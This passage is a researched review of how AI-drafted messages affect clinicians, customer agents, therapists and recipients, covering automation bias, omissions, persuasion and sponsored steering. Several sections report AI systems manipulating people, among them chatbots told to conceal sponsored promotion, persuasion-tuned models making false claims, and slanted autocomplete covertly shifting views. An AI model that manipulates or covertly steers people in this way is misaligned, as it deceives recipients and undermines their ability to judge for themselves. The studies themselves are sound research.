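Omissions are harder to catch than wrong sentences, which are at least visible. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, points out that nothing in a text indicates what is missing from it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database, but can discover that the draft omits the controlling precedent only by doing the research the tool was meant to save. A draft message to a patient may omit a sentence about when to go to the emergency department.

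*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, which found both invented and missing details. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Six drafts omitted something, but when the same physicians wrote notes on those six cases by hand, they left out the same item 58 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the missing details were minor. Another possible explanation is that doctors tend to overlook the same things the model omits, in which case their review would be a poor way to catch omissions.

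*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a study at Stanford by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), examined 1,570 real drafts from late 2024 and early 2025. A language model checked each draft for errors, using similar past messages and the clinicians' replies as a guide. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded. Choosing which drafts to use is a form of review, and it seems to work well against obvious faults. The drafts clinicians used less often greeted the patient by the wrong name, contained another patient's data or left part of the question unanswered.

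A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to send the patient for more urgent care and missing advice about warning signs. This could mean that reviewers tend to miss omissions, but the evidence is weak. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, which among 132 drafts could come from one or two messages. The automatic checker was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 drafts, it found 58 per cent of the specific errors that a physician identified, and more than half of the errors it reported were ones the physician had not marked. It also examined the drafts rather than the sent replies, so it would not have detected any advice that clinicians added before sending.

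### Evidence from diagnosis

Two randomised trials of diagnosis included planted errors, so their results can show how much harm bad advice does. Neither trial tested messages, and working through a difficult case is a different task for a physician from checking a reply.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, their scores were 14.0 percentage points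 lower, and their top diagnosis was correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation. Only half of the cases included flawed advice, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, it lowered scores by about 28 points where it appeared. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, whereas a professional reviewing a drafted reply normally sees the machine's answer whether or not they asked for it.

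Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians in the trial could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on the average of scores from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

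The trial cannot show which part of the nudge worked. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it cannot show how much of the harm from faulty advice the nudge undid. For drafted messages, the case-by-case rating is the more promising part because a busy reader can use it to decide which drafts to check more carefully. But the rating is also machine-generated, and a green light on a bad draft could make the reader check it less carefully than they would with no rating.

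Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion also matters. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians. Some made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. When the suggestion came first with an explanation written by a language model, the share of physicians who were right only in cases where the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that physicians catch errors best when they think for themselves first.

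Xu and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, which seems to contradict the trial in Pakistan. A likely reason is that their accuracy was already low. Without help, their first answer was correct for only 11.5 per cent of the photographs. Bad advice can do more damage when people start out competent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system's suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

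Drafting tools generally show the draft alongside the patient's message, which is the order that encouraged deference. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that users be required to give their own hypothesis before the AI gives its answer. Writing a whole reply first would defeat the purpose of a drafting tool. A quicker option would be for the doctor to click "today", "this week" or "no visit needed" before the draft appears. The doctor would then judge urgency independently, and urgency is what most of the harmful drafts in Boston got wrong, but a trial would be needed to find out whether one click is enough.

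### When better drafts outweigh weaker checking

If reviewers relax as drafts improve, a better model could in principle make patients less safe. Whether it does depends on the number of escaped errors, the mistakes that survive review and reach the recipient:

escaped errors = drafts × share used × share of used drafts with a serious error × share of those errors missed

A better model can make patients safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system writes 10,000 drafts and clinicians use 2,000 of them. That 20 per cent rate of use is close to the rate in the early American pilots, but the other numbers in this example are invented. If 1 per cent of the used drafts contain a serious error, 20 are dangerous, and if reviewers miss half of those, 10 errors reach patients. If a better model cuts the rate of serious errors to 0.2 per cent, only four are dangerous.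 Even if reviewers grow so trusting that they miss 90 per cent of those, an average of 3.6 errors reach patients.

| Scenario | Drafts used | With a serious error | Errors missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, fair checking | 2,000 | 1% | 50% | 10 |
| Better model, poor checking | 2,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Older model, careful checking | 2,000 | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Better model, poor checking, more use | 6,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 10.8 |

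If use stays the same, fewer errors get through whenever errors in the drafts fall by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. In the example, errors fall fivefold and the miss rate rises 1.8 times. Reviewers who already miss half of all errors can at most double their miss rate, so any model that more than halves the errors will reduce the number that reach their patients. Careful reviewers' miss rates can rise by a larger factor. If they go from missing 10 per cent of errors to missing 90 per cent, the number they miss rises from 2 to 3.6, even with the better model.

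Laboratory results suggest that when a better model makes fewer mistakes in its drafts, professionals usually miss fewer in total, even though they miss a larger share. In a simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Targets became 50 times rarer, so the total number missed still fell by a factor of about 12. But Caruso and colleagues note that few experiments have tested rates below 1 per cent, where serious errors in good drafts would probably fall.

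Better drafts would also be used more often. If clinicians used 60 per cent of them, 10.8 errors would reach patients, slightly more than with the older model. But the extra 4,000 drafts would replace replies that clinicians now write themselves, some of which also contain serious errors. In this scenario, 0.18 per cent of used drafts reach the patient with a serious error, so patients benefit overall if more than about one in 550 of the replies that the drafts replace would have contained one.

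The formula counts all serious errors equally, but the ones that remain in a good draft, such as a missing instruction to seek urgent care, may be the hardest to see. It also requires a miss rate, which a hospital cannot get from its editing logs because an unchanged draft may have been correct. Planting known errors in drafts would give an estimate and might keep reviewers alert. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets in image searches helped only when they closely resembled the real ones.

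## How drafts can steer professionals and recipients

An accurate draft can still change what the recipient does. Suppose a patient with slightly raised blood pressure asks a doctor whether to start taking tablets. One accurate reply could open with the risk of a stroke, and another with the option of exercising for three months first. A doctor could reasonably sign either, but the patient's choice might depend on which one they received.

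Drafts can influence professionals and recipients in four ways. The model may change the tone and content of replies without anyone intending it. Professionals may come to share the views that the drafts express. Recipients may find an AI-drafted message more persuasive than one the professional would have written alone. A vendor, employer or sponsor may have funded or configured the system to serve its own interests.

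### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

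These definitions suggest testing whether a message would still work if the recipient knew its purpose and could check its claims. Suppose a dentist writes, "I'd like to see you in three months instead of six." If the dentist has noticed a problem with the patient's gums, explaining this would strengthen the message. If the practice has set the software to suggest three months to everyone in order to fill empty appointments, explaining that would probably stop the message from working. The wording is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the message alone.

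Whether a message is manipulative depends on its purpose, not on whether software wrote it. Some patients might ignore a sound warning on learning that software wrote it, but that wouldn't make the warning manipulative. Drafting tools also make it possible for someone to sign a message without knowing its purpose. If a manager configures the software to fill empty appointments and the dentist doesn't know, the dentist is sincere, but the manager is manipulating patients in the dentist's name.

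Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation. The process fails to respect a person's reasoning even if the manipulation doesn't work, and the outcome is harmful if it changes the person in a way that leaves them worse off. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative phrases in drafts would be a poor way to estimate the drafts' effect on recipients. The results also differed between topics, so findings about politics may not hold for medicine.

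### Changes in tone and content that nobody intended

Early drafts were better at courtesy than at substance. At Ohio State University, two physicians assessed 201 drafts that Epic's tool wrote in reply to primary care messages (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*). They recorded strengths and limitations separately, so one draft could have both.

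| Task | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 43.3% | 17.4% |
| Setting out next steps | 36.3% | 19.4% |
| Asking for information | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| Giving information | 21.4% | 44.3% |

When drafts of replies to general questions gave information poorly, the most common fault was not addressing what the patient wanted to know. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, and newer models probably do better. The physicians saw only the patient's message and the draft, so they could not have caught errors that only the medical record would reveal. Of the six doctors who volunteered for the pilot that produced the drafts, two dropped out early and the other four voted against adopting the tool, partly because they could do much the same with features the record system already had.

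*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* compared unedited GPT-4 drafts with replies that staff at NYU Langone had sent. The drafts were more positive and more subjective, used a wider vocabulary and were harder to read. They averaged 91 words and the staff's replies 65, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sixteen primary care physicians, who did not know which replies came from the model, preferred the drafts' communication style. Of the replies they considered usable, they called 37 per cent of the drafts and 17 per cent of the staff's replies empathetic. But the physicians barely agreed with one another in their ratings, and no patients took part. Physicians are also poor substitutes for patients who struggle with medical English, because a doctor may approve a draft as clear and kind without noticing that such a patient will find it hard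 to follow.

Some of the physicians also said the drafts gave too little weight to clinical urgency. This could make a warm tone risky, since a patient with a worrying symptom might take a friendly reply to mean that nothing is wrong.

Replies to angry or upset patients are harder to draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study in which Baxter and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers to 50 negative messages with the clinicians' own. The model's answers were about three times as long, and they differed in how they related to the patient and what they proposed next. Baxter and colleagues considered the model's answers possible starting points but warned that they could escalate an emotional exchange. Better prompts fixed some of the problems but not all. A patient who is angry about being ignored may feel ignored again after reading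 three paragraphs of general sympathy.

Drafts can also favour one course of action. In the San Diego pilot, some physicians complained that the drafts focused too much on visits, according to the same review. But when the Boston oncologists edited drafts, their replies were less likely to tell patients to come in than the replies they wrote alone. Which action the drafts favour probably depends on the model, the prompt and the patients' questions. Extra visits take up patients' time and may bring a clinic money, so a patient who was often told to come in might suspect a commercial motive even if nobody had one.

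### Shifts in the professional's own view

Professionals who work with drafts every day may begin to adopt the opinions in them. The first large experiment on this effect studied ordinary writers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favor the view that social media is good for society in one group, and the view that it is bad in the other.

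People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those whose assistant was favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The assistant critical of social media shifted opinions about as far in the other direction.

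Convenience explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who hurried. Most also failed to notice the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, because the writer sees suggestions for finishing a sentence rather than an attempt to persuade. Similarly, the clinicians in Groningen could not see the prompts behind their drafts.

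*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less.

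The second experiment measured 1,097 people's views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views again moved towards the AI's side. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes a statement by Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, that "nothing helped." Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Naaman now turns to AI only after writing down some thoughts. The experiments did not test this approach, which resembles the idea of having doctors judge urgency before they see a draft.

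A doctor's situation differs from these experiments. A drafted reply appears all at once, which makes it more like the list of arguments than like suggestions that appear during typing, so each draft may have a weaker effect. Doctors also probably have firmer views about treating blood pressure than most people have about fracking. But doctors edit and sign the drafts, and may see similar ones for years, while the experiments measured only short-term effects.

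But expertise does not protect professionals completely. An article in The Transmitter argues that experts can reject every suggestion an AI system makes and still not notice that it has changed which questions they are asking. One of its examples is an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced their choice. That experiment tested a single judgement, not a lasting change of view. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* offers closer evidence of a lasting change. Its participants did a simulated diagnosis task with a biased AI system, then did the same task without it and kept making the system's errors.

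If the same thing happens to clinicians, it could affect patients who never receive a drafted message. A doctor whose drafts usually recommend waiting might begin to recommend it in the consulting room too. The effect could also be good. The customer service agents who stayed faster when their assistant was down had apparently learned from its suggestions, and a doctor could likewise learn better habits from good drafts. To check for such a shift, a hospital could have clinicians answer a set of test messages without help before they get the tool and again a year later. The Boston oncologists converged on the drafts while they had them in front of them, so that result can't show whether their unaided advice would change.

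### Persuading the recipient

The most detailed evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used language models to try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

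When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

A company that tunes its drafts until more customers renew or more patients book could end up with drafts full of claims, some of them wrong, without ever asking for a falsehood. The professional would then have more to check. Developers could cause the same problem by training the system to write drafts that professionals accept, if professionals prefer replies that sound well informed.

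These experiments tested political messages from AI, mostly in conversation, not advice from a professional the reader knows. A drafted reply is closer to the single 200-word messages that some participants read. Conversations with two of the models moved opinions 2.9 and 3.6 points more than such messages did (41 and 52 per cent more), which implies that one message moved opinions by about seven points.

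Much of AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

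This kind of speed matters little when a patient reads a message hours later, but length might matter. The Boston oncologists' replies were nearly five times as long when they edited a draft as when they wrote their own. A drafting tool therefore gives busy professionals some of what made the AI persuasive, even if they aren't trying to persuade anyone. The participants were also bad at telling which persuaders made false claims, so patients are unlikely to catch the false claims that professionals miss.

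Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the later decline may not help a patient who has to decide this week whether to have an operation.

### Whether a trusted name adds to the effect

A doctor's signature could make a draft more persuasive than the same text from a chatbot. A patient who reads "You can safely wait until Monday" has no reasons to assess and must rely on the doctor's judgement, whereas a political message usually includes reasons that readers can judge. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their participants were talking to strangers, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

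The closest direct tests change the stated author and keep the text the same. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author label. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The human label added about one point compared with the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 points favouring the AI label to 2.9 points favouring the human label, so the human label may have added something, but probably not much.

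Other experiments have found larger differences. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, reports that people often find a text less persuasive when it is labeled as coming from an AI system rather than a human, especially a human expert. In one study it covers, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, but the difference disappeared when the source was named.

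These results may differ because a name matters more when the text gives fewer reasons. The policy messages were full of evidence, whereas legal or medical advice often relies on trust. But the policy expert was unnamed, and none of these experiments used a professional the participant already knew. A clinic could run a better test by sending patients the same accurate vaccination reminder, signed either by their own doctor or by one they have never met, and comparing how many book an appointment. If the familiar name made a large difference, a small slant in the drafts would matter more than the political experiments suggest.

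### Steering that someone pays for

Software companies have sold influence over doctors before. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records that included alerts to help doctors make clinical decisions. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promoted the arrangement to the company as a good return on investment. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

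The civil settlement also covered 13 other arrangements with drug companies, and the claims about them remain allegations. According to the government, Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared and in some cases write the alert's text. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the announcement doesn't say how many they would have written without the alerts.

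A sponsor could influence patients through a drafting tool much as one did through Practice Fusion's alerts, which did not come from a language model. The vendor would add a line to the prompt for messages about pain, telling the model to mention a particular class of drug where appropriate. An alert appears to the doctor as advice from the software, whereas a draft states the sponsor's preference in the first person, and the patient receives it as the doctor's own. Each message might be medically defensible, and the slant would be visible only across hundreds of them.

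There appears to be no documented case of a sponsor paying to shape AI-drafted replies to patients, though vendors whose clinician tools depend on advertising would have a reason to allow it. In customer service, a company could easily set up its drafting tool to serve sales and retention targets, for example by offering a discount before processing a cancellation, but there is little public evidence of how companies configure these tools.

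Experiments show that instructions to promote products can work when AI talks to customers directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books had been randomly designated as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent chose one, compared with 61 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered this to 41 per cent, but then only 15 per cent of people noticed any bias. Visible "Sponsored" labels and a warning in advance did not significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book.

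The study also came close to applying the test for manipulation. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. Between 30 and 39 per cent, depending on the condition, kept the book the first time. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, this share fell by about five points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. Their first choice seems to have depended on not knowing the chatbot's purpose. The others may have liked their books, but under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, the process would still be a harm where the chatbot had hidden its aim.

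A human agent using a drafting tool reads each message before sending it and might notice that every draft recommends the same expensive plan. But the agent may be handling several chats at once and may earn a bonus for selling that plan. Also, most people in the co-writing experiments did not notice a slant in text they were using themselves.

### Templates and sales scripts

Professionals have long used other people's words. Clinics keep standard paragraphs for common questions, and call centres give agents scripts for responding to customers who want to leave. Managers write those scripts to serve the company, and customers generally know that a salesperson wants to sell. If steering through templates is acceptable, why should steering through drafts be more worrying?

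Scale is one reason, although a smaller one than it may seem. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) compares a steering language model to a salesperson who could influence millions of customers at once. A script can also reach millions, but the people delivering it can soften it or quietly drop it. A professional can also delete a slanted sentence from a draft, but only after noticing it. Because so many American hospitals use Epic's software, a change to its standard prompts could affect drafts across the country on the same day.

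If the political experiments are a guide, personalisation matters less for persuasion than many people fear, but it may do more to hide a slant. Two patients who receive the same template can compare their letters and recognise the standard paragraph. If each letter instead mentioned the patient's own medicines and holidays, they would have trouble seeing that both letters lean the same way.

The largest difference between a template and an AI drafting system is how much of it the professional can see. A nurse who uses a template can read all of it, object to a sentence and ask who wrote it. An AI system's prompt is separate from the message the patient receives, and the nurse may have no right to see it. Even someone who reads the prompt may not be able to predict the drafts, since a model can favour certain products merely because they were common in its training data.

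Drafts are easier to inspect than a salesperson's spoken pitch in one respect, because the software can store every prompt, draft and final message. Prompts could also be checked before anyone uses them. The Practice Fusion agreement required the company to hire an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before release. A similar rule could cover any instruction that a third party has paid to include in a drafting tool, but it would miss slants that come from the training data or the employer's sales targets.

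## Therapy, peer support and coaching, where the relationship is part of the service

An AI-drafted message can be accurate and unbiased and still fail a therapy client. Someone who tells a therapist that their father has died reads the reply partly for signs that the therapist took in the news, thought about it and made an effort to answer. A reply the therapist wrote is fairly good evidence of that, much better than the same words from a drafting tool, which the therapist could have sent after a glance.

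Language models can probably write well enough to draft therapists' messages. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared models' and therapists' answers to real mental health questions, and the models' answers rivalled the therapists' in perceived quality. It argues that people still hesitate to trust the models as a source of care, partly because the models lack accountability and judgement about context. A therapist who signs a draft becomes accountable for it, but adds judgement only by reading both the client's message and the draft closely.

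Some sentences in a draft make claims about the sender. "I was thinking about you after Tuesday's session" is true only if the therapist was. The therapist can't check that sentence against a record, as a doctor can check a drafted dose, and it is easy to leave in because it is kind. The physicians in the two San Diego examples kept the drafts' courtesies, but in therapy the courtesies are closer to being the content of the message.

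### The working alliance

Psychotherapy researchers call the collaborative side of the relationship the working alliance. Most use the psychologist Edward Bordin's definition, which, according to *The foundations of the working alliance in assertive community treatment teams*, covers the bond between therapist and client, the goals they set, and the tasks they agree on to reach those goals.

Clients who have a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy in person and online, which found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Differences in alliance therefore account statistically for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average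 outcome, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

The link may be only partly causal, since clients who are already improving may rate their therapist more highly. But therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is harder to explain that way. In *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, a small trial comparing online and face-to-face therapy for depression, clients' ratings of the alliance did not significantly predict improvement. However, the correlations for their overall ratings at the end of treatment were 0.20 online and 0.32 face to face, about what one would expect from the meta-analysis. The trial was probably too small to detect correlations of that size reliably.

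None of this evidence measures how AI-drafted messages affect the therapeutic alliance. A client who never finds out that AI drafted a message may feel just as well cared for. Even then, a therapist who didn't compose the reply may remember less of what the client wrote, and the client could notice that at the next session.

### The Koko experiment

The best-known test of AI drafting in emotional support involved volunteers on Koko, a nonprofit that connects people who want support with strangers who offer it. According to Edwards's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, a user on the chat platform Discord answered a bot's multiple-choice questions and described a problem in a few sentences. The bot passed this anonymously to another user, who sent back a short anonymous reply.

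In October 2022 Koko began letting the people writing replies have GPT-3 draft one, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results in a Twitter thread on 6 January 2023. The test covered about 30,000 messages and, according to Morris, provided mental health support to about 4,000 people. He reported that people rated messages composed by AI under human supervision significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

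Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature quickly. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote, adding that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty". He attributed this mainly to the lack of effort shown by a reply generated in three seconds. A physical card, he argued, can mean more than an e-card with the same words because someone went to a shop, chose it and posted it.

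Morris told the technology site Gizmodo that the "people" in that sentence were Morris and the Koko team, who had found the messages formulaic. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the company ended the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". On that account, Koko never observed a fall in recipients' ratings. Many readers, however, understood Morris to mean that recipients had turned against the messages when they learned how they were made. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy*, for example, reported that users stopped rating them highly.

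Recipients saw a notification labeled "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)", according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). If they saw the label before rating the messages, they preferred the AI-assisted ones despite it, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson usually drawn. But the label was vague. Users already exchanged messages with a Koko bot, so they may have thought it referred to how the message was delivered rather than who wrote it.

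The ratings are weak evidence. Morris said there were no official data to share. The volunteers chose when to use the AI, and may have used it for the easier posts. The AI-assisted replies also arrived faster, so recipients may have rated them higher for that reason.

### The dispute over consent

Morris's thread drew more than eight million views and a lot of anger, mostly about whether recipients had agreed to take part. Morris said Koko had explained the AI's role when users joined. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports Morris's later statement that the feature was "opt-in", but also that users did not appear to have received any warning. Morris also said that recipients could choose not to read an AI-assisted message. These statements are compatible if it was the volunteers writing the replies who opted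 in, but the published accounts don't make that clear. Koko had promised "real people who truly get you" in its introduction on Discord.

Morris also argued that the test would be exempt from rules on informed consent because Koko did not plan to publish the results, users were anonymous, and a person checked each reply before it went out. American law may not have required consent anyway, since the federal rules on research with human subjects mainly apply to projects with federal funding, and Morris said Koko had none. Edwards and Gizmodo corrected articles that had suggested such research was illegal.

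Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, said organisations should seek an ethics review even when they don't have to, and asked how Koko had kept people in acute crisis out of the test. Morris replied that Koko always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines. Art Caplan, a medical ethicist at NYU, called the experiment "highly unethical" if it was done without clients' knowledge or consent, according to *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*. Koko later said it was looking at ways to set up an outside review.

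The volunteer's check makes the message safer, but it doesn't mean the recipient has consented. Someone who came to Koko to hear from another person might reasonably have wanted to decide whether a message written by a machine and approved by a person was good enough.

### Suggestions on the supporter's own words

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, tested HAILEY, a system that suggests ways to make a supporter's reply more empathic. If the supporter accepts help from a pop-up, HAILEY proposes sentences to add or replacements for existing ones, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!"

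The researchers recruited 300 people from TalkLife, a peer support platform. They gave everyone brief training in empathy, then randomly assigned 139 to write with access to HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Each participant answered ten old posts from the platform, none about suicide or self-harm. Other TalkLife users then compared the two groups' replies. They found the HAILEY group's more empathic 47 per cent of the time and the other group's 37 per cent of the time, and judged them equal 16 per cent of the time.

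A language model also scored the empathy of each reply from 0 to 6.

| Supporters | Writing alone | With HAILEY | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% |
| Those who found writing replies hard | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% |

With HAILEY, the people who struggled came close to matching everyone else. But participants reported their difficulties only at the end of the trial, when using HAILEY might have changed how hard they found the task, so the two rows may not be comparable. A second comparison avoids this problem by grouping people by the experience they reported at the start. Those with no experience of peer support improved by 33.7 per cent, and those with experience by 12.5 per cent.

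Sharma, Lin and colleagues also report that participants who had access to HAILEY but never consulted it wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13, and suggest that using it could have helped them. But the group without access averaged 1.48, so the participants who never consulted it probably differed from the others to begin with.

The people who wrote the original posts never saw the replies, so the trial measured how empathic the replies looked to others, not whether they made a distressed person feel understood. It also ran outside the platform and lasted about 20 minutes per person, with no continuing relationship to strengthen or damage.

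### Writing for someone and commenting on what they wrote

A supporter who attempts an answer before asking for feedback has to read the post and think about it, so the reply still reflects some of the attention the recipient takes it to show. With Koko's tool, by contrast, a volunteer could send a reply without having thought of one. Writing first may also protect supporters against anchoring on the feedback, because they have already formed their own view.

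The boundary between feedback and drafting is less sharp in practice. Supporters could ask HAILEY for help at any point, and one said its feedback helped them start when they didn't know how. Users most often clicked its sentences straight into their replies, and someone who types "hi, sorry to hear that" and then accepts three insertions has sent a message that HAILEY largely drafted. Others took only an idea and put it in their own words. One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing" as the person asking for help, so a supporter who sent one of these unchanged would have claimed an experience they never had.

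The researchers gave 30 other participants a version that scored their empathy but didn't suggest any wording. Human and automatic ratings of the results conflicted, and participants found the scores harder to act on than suggested sentences.

A third design leaves the writing to the professional. Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026), in *CAIA in Practice*, gave 34 German counsellors a system that analysed clients' emails. It summarised the case, offered hypotheses about the client's relationships and suggested methods for the next step. Students played the clients in 36 email exchanges over four weeks.

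The counsellors opened the suggested methods most often and the hypotheses next, and had one or the other open in about a quarter of the sessions in which they typed a reply. They wrote 33 negative comments about the system and 25 positive ones. On balance they liked the suggested methods, and some said these made it easy to start writing. They criticised the hypotheses as superficial but kept opening them, perhaps because a counsellor can learn from working out why a hypothesis is wrong. A wrong sentence in a draft is riskier because the client will receive it if the counsellor overlooks it.

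Koko's and HAILEY's figures can't show whether drafts or feedback help recipients more, because the two tests used different tools, posts and raters, and Koko published no data. To compare the two directly, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to get drafts, feedback or neither, tell recipients about this in advance, and ask them afterwards whether they felt understood and would write again.

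### Therapists who used ChatGPT

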